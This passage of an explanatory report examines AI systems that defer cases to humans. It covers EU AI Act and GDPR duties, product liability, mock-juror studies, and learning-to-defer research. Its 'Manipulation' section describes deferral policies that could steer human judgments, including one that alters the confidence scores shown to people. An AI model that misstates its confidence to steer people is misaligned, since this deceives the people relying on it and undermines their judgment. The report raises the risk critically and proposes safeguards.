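The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions supplied with a system must contain, including the system's expected accuracy, the circumstances that affect it and the measures for human oversight. Article 13 does not mention coverage or deferral rates. A provider could therefore report 95% accuracy for a model that answers only 80% of cases, and a hospital could take that figure to apply to every patient. But the instructions must be complete, clear and help deployers interpret the output, so leaving out the deferral rate would be hard to defend. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for specific groups of people, which could reveal that a model defers far more often for some of them.

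The deployer's duties are relevant to the dermatologist's working conditions. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A clinician with two minutes for a diagnosis that takes ten has the competence and authority but not enough time. Article 26 doesn't mention time, so it is unclear whether "support" includes it. The article's purpose favours including it, since nobody can oversee a system effectively without time to look at the case. However, a hospital could point out that Article 26 also preserves its freedom to organise its own resources.

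Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. A hospital that found more missed illness among patients whose cases the system deferred might have to suspend the system, even if the answers it did give were excellent.

Someone whose case an AI system deferred may have a right to know that the system was involved. Under Article 26, deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or assist in making them, must tell those people that the system is being used on them. The better reading is that this duty still applies when a bank's model abstains and passes an application to a loan officer. The bank might argue that the model did not assist with that application, but the duty depends on what the system is for, and the model had already processed the applicant's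 data before it abstained.

### Does a human decision fall outside the rules on automated decisions?

The EU's data protection law already applies, unlike the postponed parts of the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the refusal of an online loan application without human involvement.

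The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in 2023 and usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data. The agency told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

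The CJEU held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the score plays such a determining role, Article 22 still applies to its calculation even when a human step follows at the bank. The CJEU reasoned that agencies and banks could otherwise avoid the rules, because the agency would say it had made no decision and the bank would not have the information needed to explain the score.

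The consequences of falling under Article 22 are also settled. The Court treats the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on her explicit consent. If a bank relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can still give her view, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene. She is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

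Deferring some cases therefore doesn't change what the law requires for the others. If a bank's model decides 80% of applications alone and sends 20% to staff, the bank still needs an exception for each applicant in the 80%. Deferral also doesn't satisfy the right to human intervention. A model defers cases when its confidence is low, but applicants are most likely to demand a person after the model has refused them, and it may have refused them wrongly and with high confidence.

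The deferred applications are harder to classify, because SCHUFA concerned a person who relied on a score and here the loan officer decides without one. If she studies the application and makes up her own mind, the decision is not, on any ordinary reading, based solely on automated processing, and the reasoning in SCHUFA doesn't change this. But if the screen shows her the model's best guess along with the deferral notice, she does have a score to rely on, and a bank whose staff nearly always followed the guess would be close to the facts of SCHUFA.

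A missing credit score can also determine whether someone gets a loan. Suppose a credit agency returns "no score available" for an applicant with little credit history, and the bank's software automatically refuses everyone without a score. The bank has made an automated decision, even though the agency abstained. If a loan officer instead reviews the file but refuses nearly everyone without a score, the agency's abstention has much the same effect as a low score did in SCHUFA, so one could argue by analogy that the abstention is itself a decision.

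Some of the CJEU's reasoning supports that analogy. The judgment describes "decision" as a broad concept that covers a number of acts that may affect a person in many ways, and it warns against interpretations that let companies circumvent Article 22. But the Court was answering a question about a probability value, and an abstention gives no probability that the applicant will repay. An agency that has no data on someone has also arguably not evaluated that person.

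Evidence about what loan officers do would probably matter more than either argument. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that SCHUFA rests on a factual finding that low scores nearly always led to refusal. A high refusal rate among deferred applicants would not prove that deferral leads to refusal, because these applicants may be weaker on average. Stronger evidence would be that loan officers refuse the same application more often when they are told the model deferred it than when they are not.

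Deferral also makes people wait. A one-day delay would hardly count as a significant effect, but a two-month delay could make an applicant lose the house she wanted to buy. SCHUFA does not settle whether an automated choice to put someone in a slow queue can be a decision under Article 22.

### Who pays for harm?

A patient whose melanoma goes unnoticed could sue the dermatologist and the hospital for negligence, or the software maker for supplying a defective product. According to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a radiologist is liable if a patient suffered harm, the radiologist's conduct caused it, and the radiologist was at fault. The same elements would apply to a dermatologist. In a product liability claim, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

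The EU revised its product liability rules in Directive 2024/2853. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, software is a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It will cover products placed on the market or put into service from that date, while the 1985 directive will continue to apply to earlier products. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress.

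The table compares three ways in which a patient with melanoma might receive a wrong diagnosis.

| What happened | Question for the dermatologist and hospital | Question for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| The model called the mole harmless and the dermatologist agreed | Should she have noticed the mistake? | Was the model less safe than people are entitled to expect? |
| The model deferred and she called the mole harmless | Would a competent colleague with enough time have recognised it? | Did the deferral notice or the instructions mislead her? |
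| The model should have deferred but called the mole harmless | Was it reasonable to rely on the model? | Did the abstention function fail? |

A wrong answer does not prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect a model that never errs. The patient would need evidence that this model erred more often than it should, or in ways that its instructions did not disclose. If she proves a defect that contributed to her harm, the dermatologist's own mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her. The directive explicitly bars reducing a manufacturer's liability because of a third party's act or omission.

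The manufacturer is in the strongest position when the model defers and the dermatologist errs, because it can argue that the model handed over a case beyond its limits, as designed. The ordinary standard of negligence then applies to the dermatologist, who had no advice to follow or reject. A hospital that gave her two minutes per case might share the liability or bear it alone, depending on national law, which the directive leaves in place for fault-based claims.

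The manufacturer could still be liable if the deferral itself was unsafe. Under the directive, courts must consider a product's presentation, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes use resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". If doctors predictably read a blank as "no disease", a product that displays blanks without explaining them is arguably defective. Jabbour and colleagues' results would give the patient some support, but they are too uncertain to establish that doctors generally make this mistake. This argument rests on the directive's wording, and no court has tested it.

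A patient may find a defect easier to prove when the model gave a wrong answer where it should have abstained than when it was simply wrong, because she can compare its behaviour with the manufacturer's own rule. If the manufacturer's instructions state that the model defers whenever confidence is below 80%, and the log records that it called her mole harmless at 60%, she doesn't have to establish how accurate such models should be. A court could presume a defect if it regarded this as an obvious malfunction. It must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed in that purpose, and the patient could argue that this is the purpose of the abstention function.

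The claim is harder if the model followed its rule correctly but was overconfident. The patient would then have to argue that the manufacturer should have measured the model's confidence against its results. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and proving it is excessively difficult for technical reasons. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption. In most member states, it may also have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It would struggle to use this defence here because methods for checking a model's confidence are well known.

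The patient also cannot win merely by showing that a rival's model would have deferred, because under the directive the existence of a better product does not by itself make another one defective. But a product is presumed defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. Once the AI Act's duties apply to medical devices in 2028, patients may argue that an omitted deferral rate or a poorly designed oversight function is such a breach.

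Too much abstention could also cause harm. If a cautious threshold hid the model's estimate that the mole was probably a melanoma, the dermatologist may have missed a reason to order a biopsy. A court would have to decide whether people are entitled to expect a warning then. The manufacturer could reply that showing doubtful predictions also misleads doctors, as it did in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

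If the hospital chose the threshold itself, the patient may need to direct her claim elsewhere. The directive treats an organisation that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. It can also treat an organisation as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Choosing a threshold within the range the manufacturer allows would hardly count as a substantial modification, because the manufacturer foresaw it. A hospital that switched off abstention to save staff time would be more likely to be treated as a manufacturer.

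If a patient uses an app at home, it shows "no result for this image", and she never sees a doctor, the manufacturer could argue that her own fault contributed to the harm. Such fault can reduce or eliminate the manufacturer's liability even if the app was defective. Much would depend on whether the app gave her instructions on what to do next.

The directive offers the loan applicant little. It compensates for death, physical or psychological injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. A refused loan or a long delay doesn't fall into any of these categories, so she would have to rely on data protection law or on national rules about fault.

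### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Lawyers know the standard for negligence better than they know how jurors will apply it to AI. US law has traditionally required doctors to use the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have, and jurors often decide whether they did. Several experiments have asked members of the public to judge invented malpractice cases, but none included an AI system that abstained, so the results apply to deferral only by analogy.

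Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed answers from the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating a patient for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a far higher one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability.

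| AI's advice | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| Non-standard dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Participants judged doctors more favourably for giving the standard dose and for following the AI, but following the AI had the larger effect. It raised doctors' average scores by 1.22 points, whichever dose they gave. Giving the standard dose raised them by 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor followed the AI. So when the AI recommended the non-standard dose, doctors who followed it were judged more favourably than doctors who gave the standard dose. Legal scholars had warned of the opposite, that following unusual advice from an AI would increase doctors' risk of liability.

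After a deferral, a doctor can't gain from agreeing with the AI or lose by contradicting it. If she gives the standard dose, jurors might rate her between 4.55 and 5.77. This range is a guess, and Tobia and colleagues state that their study does not cover doctors who received no advice from an AI. Jurors might also be harsher than that, because the deferral warned her that the case was difficult and she could have asked for a second opinion.

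In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, which Medicine@Brown (2025) describes, participants considered a patient's lawsuit over a brain bleed that a radiologist had missed. Half sided with the patient when an AI had also missed the bleed, and noticeably more did when the AI had found it. When the AI had missed it and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third.

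These results raise a problem for systems that hide their predictions. A model might suspect a bleed, defer because its confidence was low, and show the radiologist nothing. The patient's lawyer might then obtain the hidden prediction in a lawsuit and tell the jury that the AI had found the bleed. In Bernstein and colleagues' scenario, this counted against the radiologist. Blaming a radiologist who never saw the prediction would be unfair, and jurors might blame the hospital or manufacturer instead. No experiment has tested whom they would blame.

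The radiologist's lawyer could tell jurors how much more often doctors are wrong on deferred scans than on scans in general. If jurors respond to this as they did to the AI's error rate, they will be more forgiving of her. But a high error rate on deferred scans could also lead jurors to ask why the hospital had only one doctor reading those scans.

How a hospital fits AI into a doctor's routine can also affect how jurors judge the doctor. In an experiment published in March 2026 and announced by Penn State, mock jurors considered a case in which an AI alerted a radiologist to a problem on a scan, the radiologist reached the wrong conclusion, and the patient suffered brain damage. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he had read the scan once, after seeing the alert. That fell to 53% if he had read it alone first and then again with the AI's result.

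A doctor who receives a deferral without a prediction also reads the scan independently, which might count in her favour, but she may read it only once. The experiment changed both the number of readings and the independence of the first, so it does not show which influenced the jurors. If the second reading did, deferral offers no such protection unless the hospital arranges a second reading.

These experiments cover only part of the law. Participants in Tobia and colleagues' study heard no expert witnesses, who would normally explain to jurors what competent doctors do, and many real cases settle before reaching a jury. In some countries, jurors have no role in these cases. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examines the question for legal systems in which court-appointed experts determine liability.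 The prospect of liability is also likely to affect which tools hospitals adopt and what developers build, as *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out. A hospital worried mainly about claims against its doctors might prefer a system that always gives advice, since agreeing with it seems to protect the doctors, even if deferral would be safer for patients.

### Laws that require a handover

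Some laws require a system or its operator to direct people to human help, regardless of how confident the model is. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with their users. To offer one, an operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. New York has had a similar rule since November 2025.

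This duty differs from deferral in the technical sense. The operator doesn't have to transfer the conversation to a counsellor or alert anyone. The user receives a phone number and must decide whether to call it, at a time when that may be hardest. The referral may also come when the chatbot could have given an accurate reply, because the trigger is the user's risk rather than the model's uncertainty.

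From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The reports won't show how many of the people referred contact a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so a cautious operator has a reason to show the referral notice at any hint of distress. Users who see it after every sad remark may stop reading it, as doctors do with frequent alerts, though nobody seems to have measured this for crisis referrals.

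Under the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision based on a contract or consent can demand human intervention. This right doesn't depend on the software detecting that the person needs it, but the person has to know that an automated decision took place and be willing to challenge it. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to ask for help, which is a good reason for California to require the operator to act first.

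## Can the decision to abstain allow for how people respond?

A deferral rule can allow for people's responses if its designer knows how their accuracy changes with the number of cases they receive and with what the system tells them. The calculation is simple, but the data are hard to get because people's past performance reflects the rule in force at the time. Of five methods proposed since 2022, only one has been tested live with new users.

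### When a larger load makes people less accurate

Suppose a clinic's model is right on 95% of the easiest 80% of moles, 65% of the next 10% and 50% of the hardest 10%. The clinic can defer either the hardest 10% or the hardest 20% to its dermatologist. The table shows the combined accuracy of the model and the dermatologist across all moles.

| Dermatologist's accuracy on deferred moles | 10% deferred | 20% deferred |
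|---|---|---|
| 70% with either load | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| 70% with the smaller load, 66% with the larger | 89.5% | 89.2% |

If her accuracy stays at 70%, the clinic should defer 20%. If the larger load lowers it to 66%, the clinic should defer only 10%. The break-even point is 67.5%, where deferring 20% gives 89.5%, the same as deferring 10%.

Even at 66% accuracy, the dermatologist is slightly better than the model on the middle group, so a rule that compares the two case by case would send her those moles. This gains 0.1 percentage points on the middle group, but the extra work lowers her accuracy on the hardest moles from 70% to 66%, which loses 0.4 points.

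The same reasoning works for any deferral rate *d*. Let *h*(*d*) be the person's accuracy at that rate and *m*(*d*) the model's accuracy on the next case it would hand over. Deferring slightly more cases raises joint accuracy only if:

*h*(*d*) − *m*(*d*) > −*d* × *h*′(*d*)

Here *h*′(*d*) is the rate at which the person's accuracy changes as *d* rises. Under the independence assumption it is zero, and the rule is to defer when the person is more accurate than the model. If the person's accuracy falls as *d* rises, the right-hand side is positive, so the person has to be more accurate than the model by enough to make up for the extra mistakes on all the other deferred cases.

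The best deferral rate also depends on the deferral notice, so the clinic has to choose the two together. Suppose a good notice raised the dermatologist's accuracy by 3.5 points at either load, the gain that Bondi and colleagues measured with wildlife photographs. She would be right on 73.5% of the smaller set and 69.5% of the larger one. Joint accuracy would be 89.85% with 10% deferred and 89.9% with 20%. The larger rate would again be slightly better, because the notice would help on twice as many moles.

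### How new data can confirm a bad rule

The clinic doesn't know in advance that a larger load will lower the dermatologist's accuracy. Suppose it starts by deferring 10% and records that she is right 70% of the time. At that accuracy, deferring 20% looks better, so the clinic switches, and her accuracy falls to 66%.

If the clinic repeats the calculation with her new accuracy of 66%, the switch will wrongly appear justified. Deferring 20% gives 89.2% and deferring 10% appears to give 89.1%, but going back to 10% would restore her accuracy to 70% and give 89.5%. More data from the current rule will not reveal the mistake, because each calculation assumes that her accuracy is the same under both rules. The clinic has to compare results from both rates.

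In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) compare this kind of problem to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. Their method is one of the five.

### Learning when to advise

The live test is Noti and Chen's experiment, in which people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release. A second model, the advising policy, received the defendant's description, the algorithm's prediction and the person's first prediction. It showed the algorithm's prediction only if it estimated that this prediction was likely to be more accurate than the person's.

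Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 stored predictions from 250 people who had worked without the algorithm. When 218 new people used the finished system, the policy correctly predicted whether the algorithm was more accurate than they were in 74% of cases. Among people who always saw the algorithm's prediction, that prediction was more accurate than their own only 42% of the time.

With selective advice, people scored 0.781, still below the 0.801 the algorithm scored alone. People scored 0.825 with a policy that used the real outcomes to decide when to advise. No real system could know the outcomes, but the result shows that people and the algorithm can do better together than the algorithm alone.

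The policy also changed which mistakes people made. Noti and Chen counted a prediction above 30% as "high risk". People with selective advice wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for people with constant advice. But they also wrongly rated 51% of the defendants who broke their terms as low risk, compared with 42% for people with constant advice. A court that cares more about one kind of mistake might not choose the policy with the best average score.

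The policy is based on whether the algorithm is likely to be more accurate than the person, but not on whether the person will use the advice well. It does adapt as people learn. As the experiment went on, people's first predictions matched or beat the algorithm's more often, and the policy then gave them advice less often.

### Fitting abstention to one person

*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) presents a method that adds the person's likely reaction to the calculation. The method also counts the time and effort she spends when the advice contradicts her own judgement.

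Consider a decision with two options, where a wrong choice has a loss of 1. The system disagrees with the person and has probability *q* of being right. She accepts such advice with probability *a*, and dealing with the disagreement has a cost of α. If the system abstains, the expected loss is *q*, because she is wrong whenever the system is right. If it advises, the expected loss is:

*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q* + α

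Advising is therefore worthwhile only if *a*(2*q* − 1) is greater than α. Suppose the system is 80% likely to be right and a disagreement is a tenth as bad as a wrong decision (α = 0.1). The system should advise someone who accepts such advice half the time, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is greater than 0.1. It should abstain with someone who accepts it only 15% of the time, because 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, which is less than 0.1.

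The method first estimates *a* from practice cases in which the person gets advice from an ordinary model, states her confidence in each decision, and accepts or rejects the advice. It then builds a set of if-then rules for advising her. It starts with no rules, so she decides everything, and repeatedly tries adding, removing or replacing one. It keeps changes that reduce the total expected loss, though early in the search it sometimes keeps a worse set to avoid settling too soon.

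Wolczynski and colleagues tested the method on real datasets but simulated how people would decide and respond to advice. The fitted adviser added more value than the alternatives. The usual kind of adviser, trained only for accuracy, produced the greatest losses compared with letting the person decide alone. These results depend on how well the simulation matches real people.

The later financial experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues suggests that people's willingness to accept advice can change when a system begins to abstain, so it is doubtful to assume that it stays the same. Self-rated experts had an acceptance rate of 38% under constant advice and 53% when the adviser sometimes abstained. If the system is 62% likely to be right and α is again 0.1, it should abstain at the first rate (0.38 × 0.24 = 0.09) but advise at the second (0.53 × 0.24 = 0.13). A system fitted during a period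 of constant advice could therefore abstain too often.

The financial experiment led its researchers to propose a simpler kind of fitting. New users would rate their own expertise on a short questionnaire, and the system would sometimes abstain with confident users but always advise the others. This needs far less data, but the evidence for it is thin, since the fall in acceptance among less confident participants may have been due to chance. The researchers' advice to analyse trials separately for confident and less confident users is easier to accept, because an average can show no effect when one group gains and the other loses.

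### Allowing for fatigue

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) let human accuracy depend on how many cases the system has already deferred in a session. Accuracy first rises as the person warms up, then declines along an S-shaped curve. If the person has received *n* cases, accuracy during the decline is:

*w*(*n*) = *w*_low + (*w*_high − *w*_low) / (1 + exp(*k*(*n* − *n*₀)))

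Here *w*_high and *w*_low are the person's highest and lowest accuracy, *n*₀ is the load at which accuracy falls fastest, and *k* sets how steep the fall is. On one of their curves, a person's accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. In a session of 100 cases, the steepest fall comes after about 38 deferrals.

The system learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions. For each case, it uses the image and the number of earlier deferrals to choose between the model and the person, and it scores a point if the one it chooses is right. A penalty grows when the system defers too much or too little, which keeps the deferral rate near a target. Because the goal is a high score over the whole session, the system can learn to let the model decide a borderline case, such as a mole from the middle group in the clinic example, to preserve the person's accuracy for the hardest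 ones.

The method was more accurate than four earlier ones at every deferral rate on four image collections, including slides of colon tissue. But every human answer was simulated using a fatigue curve, and the curves used in testing had the same form as those used in training. The simulated person made as many mistakes on easy images as on hard ones and recovered only between sessions. The results show that the method works if people tire this way, but whether they do wasn't tested. The method also did best when the simulated person hardly tired, so some of its advantage may come from something other than allowing for fatigue.

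### Following a person whose accuracy changes

A person's accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to the system, such as the time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

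The method applies the basic deferral rule with the person's current accuracy instead of a fixed figure. One version learns a separate deferral rule for each point in a session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the person's last checked answer was right. The system can learn whether the person was right only on cases it deferred, since the person never answered the others.

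Mou and colleagues tested the method on everyday images, with simulated people whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. The version with the recurrent network beat ordinary learning to defer by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. They then replayed 200 real answers from each annotator, which also reflected which images each annotator found hard. The gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

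They also simulated a radiologist whose accuracy varied over a working week. The system's score for telling chest X-rays with a finding from those without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers had exaggerated the changes in the radiologist's accuracy to make the methods easier to compare, so a hospital should expect a smaller gain.

The replayed answers are real, but the annotators gave them while labelling every image, not in response to a deferral. Accuracy in these tests depends on the point in the session, not on how many cases were deferred. In the clinic example, the method could detect that the dermatologist was making more mistakes and send her fewer moles, but it would not predict that sending her more moles would cause those mistakes. It may also fail to detect that she has recovered if it has stopped deferring to her. Mou and colleagues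 suggest deferring an occasional case to check for recovery.

### Choosing what to show along with when to defer

For each case, Gao and colleagues' system chooses whether to involve a person, what to show her and how to combine her answer with the model's. It might show the model's prediction with its confidence, or add a warning that the model may be unreliable.

The system learns from past cases to predict the outcome of each combination of choices. It starts by treating all outcomes as equally likely. It then checks for a policy whose predicted loss differs from the loss in the records, corrects its predictions, and repeats this until it finds no large difference. A hospital can then enter the current cost of a doctor's time, and the system selects the choice with the lowest expected loss without being retrained.

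Gao and colleagues prove that the resulting policy will be nearly as good as the best policy in a specified set. The proof requires that the past system tried every choice on every kind of case with some minimum probability, and the method needs more records if some choices were rarely tried. Such records would solve the problem of the clinic that knows only its current rule, but few hospitals are likely to have them, because a hospital would have had to randomize when its system deferred and what it displayed.

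The proof also assumes that people will respond to a given display as they did in the past. It therefore covers how the notice affects people, but not any fall in their accuracy when the new policy sends them more cases.

One test used 159 radiologists' assessments of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI predictions. The system could use the AI alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the AI's prediction. With no cost for radiologists' time, the system scored about 0.025 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the best single option applied to every image. At a small cost per consultation, it used radiologists for 54% of decisions about one condition but under 2% of those about another. At higher costs, it always used the AI alone. The test set had only 65 X-rays, so small differences could be due to chance.

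The other tests relied partly on simulators fitted to people's recorded reactions to AI advice. When there was no penalty for human input, the system judged whether text was sarcastic correctly 80.6% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the best fixed policy. It had no advantage in judging art. The recorded participants and many of the radiologists had seen AI predictions, which makes these data more relevant than answers from people working alone. But no new participants worked under the policies the method produced.

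### What tests on stored answers leave out

| Method | What people's answers can depend on | Human answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Noti and Chen | Advice shown in the live system | New people using the system |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | The person's skill, her confidence and the system's confidence | Simulated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Number of cases already deferred | Simulated |
| Mou and colleagues | Point in the session | Simulated, and stored answers from people labelling every image |
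| Gao and colleagues | What the system displays | Stored answers from people with and without AI, and simulators fitted to such data |

A test on stored answers treats a person's past answer about a case as her response to the deferral. If she gave that answer while working alone, the test relies on the independence assumption. In the clinic example, it would put the dermatologist's accuracy at 70% for either load and predict 90% joint accuracy for the larger one. The clinic would actually get 89.2%, so it would choose the wrong rate if it relied on the test.

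Stored answers are still useful because they are cheap and let researchers compare many methods on the same cases and check whether people are right where a model is wrong. Noti and Chen used them to train a policy that later worked with new people. But a method that succeeds on stored answers may still fail once people react to it, and if it does poorly on them, the cause may have nothing to do with human reactions.

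A simulation can include only the reactions its designers put in. None of the four methods that don't use a live test lets people's accuracy depend on both the load and the notice, though the clinic example shows that the best choice of one can depend on the other.

### Manipulation

A system that can predict when people will accept advice could also be used to steer them. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang want advice to be convincing as well as accurate, and Gao and colleagues warn that their framework "risks manipulating human judgments". One policy that Gao and colleagues compare changes the confidence score people see in order to improve their answers. This misleads people about the model's confidence, and in the simulations it raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

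Noti and Chen address this worry by keeping the prediction separate from the decision to show it. They train the algorithm only to be accurate, so it cannot learn to give biased predictions to influence people. This safeguard is only partial, because a policy that showed only high-risk predictions would push people towards harsher decisions even if every prediction were unbiased.

As a further safeguard, designers could let the system choose only among truthful displays, which Gao and colleagues' method allows because the designer specifies the options. Designers could also ask whether a practice would still work if people knew about it. For example, a clinic could tell its dermatologist that it sends her fewer borderline moles late in the day without losing the benefit, but if it told her that it displays 95% confidence when the model is 80% sure, it couldn't expect her to keep believing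 the display.

Abstaining because someone tends to reject advice can harm other people. Under the formula for fitted advice, a doctor who accepts only 15% of the advice that contradicts her gets no such advice, even when it is 80% likely to be right. This saves her time, but her patients lose the small chance that a warning would change her mind. The cost of disagreement, α, therefore needs to reflect the patients' interests as well as the doctor's convenience.

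### Surveillance at work

Methods that track a person's accuracy need records of her mistakes. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that employers could use these records to monitor individual workers, and say they should be used only to decide when to defer. They also mention that a system could use biomarkers (bodily measurements) to describe an expert's current state. A hospital might then know how tired each radiologist is from minute to minute.

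A promise to restrict the use of these records may not last, because a manager who has them will be tempted to use them in appraisals. The records would also be misleading in an appraisal if the person received mainly hard cases.

Collecting less information is a stronger protection, and Mou and colleagues' results suggest that it need not reduce accuracy much. In their tests with everyday images, withholding all feedback about the person's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, because the usual pattern over a session provided most of the benefit. Feedback helped more when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but still added at most 0.58 points. Zhang and colleagues' method needs only a count of deferred cases, not a record of the individual's mistakes. A hospital could therefore start with general patterns of fatigue and ask for individual records only if it can show that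 they prevent enough errors to justify collecting them.

Taking cases away from a tired person also gives more decisions to the model, which reduces human oversight. Mou and colleagues say that experts should still be able to override the system. An employer can also change the conditions that make people less accurate. If the clinic in the example hired a second dermatologist to share the larger load and both were right 70% of the time, it could defer 20% of moles and reach 90% accuracy. A system that treats fatigue as fixed would leave the extra moles to the model and reach 89.5%.

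## Which studies are still needed?

The existing experiments leave gaps that comparing their results cannot fill. Bondi and colleagues had no group that worked without AI. The clinical experiment in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025, retitled in revision) had no group whose tool withheld predictions without notice. Neither experiment gave people a reason for the deferral. A single experiment with five groups, each working under different conditions, would fill these gaps.

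### A five-arm experiment

Five groups of participants would judge the same cases, such as descriptions of patients with breathing difficulties. One group would work without AI and never be told about it. The other four would use a system that answers most cases but is unreliable on some. On the unreliable cases, the first of these four groups would still see the system's prediction, the second would see nothing, the third would see a notice that the system had left the case to them, and the fourth would see the same notice with a reason. The researchers would compare all five groups on those cases.

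| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Notice and no AI | Whether people decide deferred cases as they would alone |
| Silent withholding and no AI | The effect of using an AI system that sometimes shows nothing |
| Notice and silent withholding | The effect of the message itself |
| Notice with a reason and notice alone | The effect of the reason |
| Prediction shown and silent withholding | The effect of seeing an unreliable prediction |

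The main outcomes would be accuracy, missed treatments and unnecessary treatments. If people did as well with the notice as without AI, designers could keep using unaided answers to estimate how a system will perform. If they missed more treatments with the notice than with silent withholding, designers should reword or drop the notice. If they missed more under both conditions than without AI, the missing prediction would be more likely to be the cause, and better wording might not help.

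Two further measurements would help explain the results. Bondi and colleagues suggest recording how long people take, which would show whether a notice makes them look harder. Researchers should also ask participants at the end what they thought a missing prediction meant, because people in the silent group may notice the gap and invent an explanation for it.

The reason given in the fifth arm has to be true. Nahar and colleagues assigned reasons to refusals as part of their experimental design, and they caution that these were not verified reports of a model's internal state. A hospital's software would need to give a reason that could be verified, such as a blurred image. Researchers also need to test the wording before the main experiment. Wolczynski and colleagues tried versions of their instructions on 360 people and ran a pilot with 113 more.

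A later experiment could add a condition in which the system shows a short list of possible diagnoses instead of withholding an answer. *Should I stay or should I show?* describes a randomised trial in which people were more accurate when the length of the list varied with the model's uncertainty than when it was fixed.

### Why the order must be random

Researchers can save money by testing each person under several conditions, but then they have to randomise the order. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the clinicians always worked without AI first. If half of them had started with the tool, practice and tiredness would have affected both conditions about equally.

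Randomising the order of conditions does not remove carry-over, in which one condition changes how people behave in the next. Someone who has seen several deferral notices knows that the system withholds predictions, and may interpret an unexplained missing prediction differently from someone who has never seen a notice. People who have used the system also cannot later be tested as if they had never heard of it. The safest design assigns each person to one condition and randomises the order of the cases.

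### How many people the experiment needs

Clinicians working without AI in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. A fall to 57% would be large enough to matter to patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each arm needs this many independent decisions:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.05² ≈ 1,510

The factor 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. But decisions by the same person are not independent, because a good clinician tends to be right repeatedly. If each person makes nine decisions on unreliable cases and the correlation between them is 0.1, the number has to rise by a factor of:

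1 + (9 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.8

Each arm then needs about 2,720 decisions, or 302 people, and the whole experiment about 1,510 people. These numbers depend heavily on the size of the effect.

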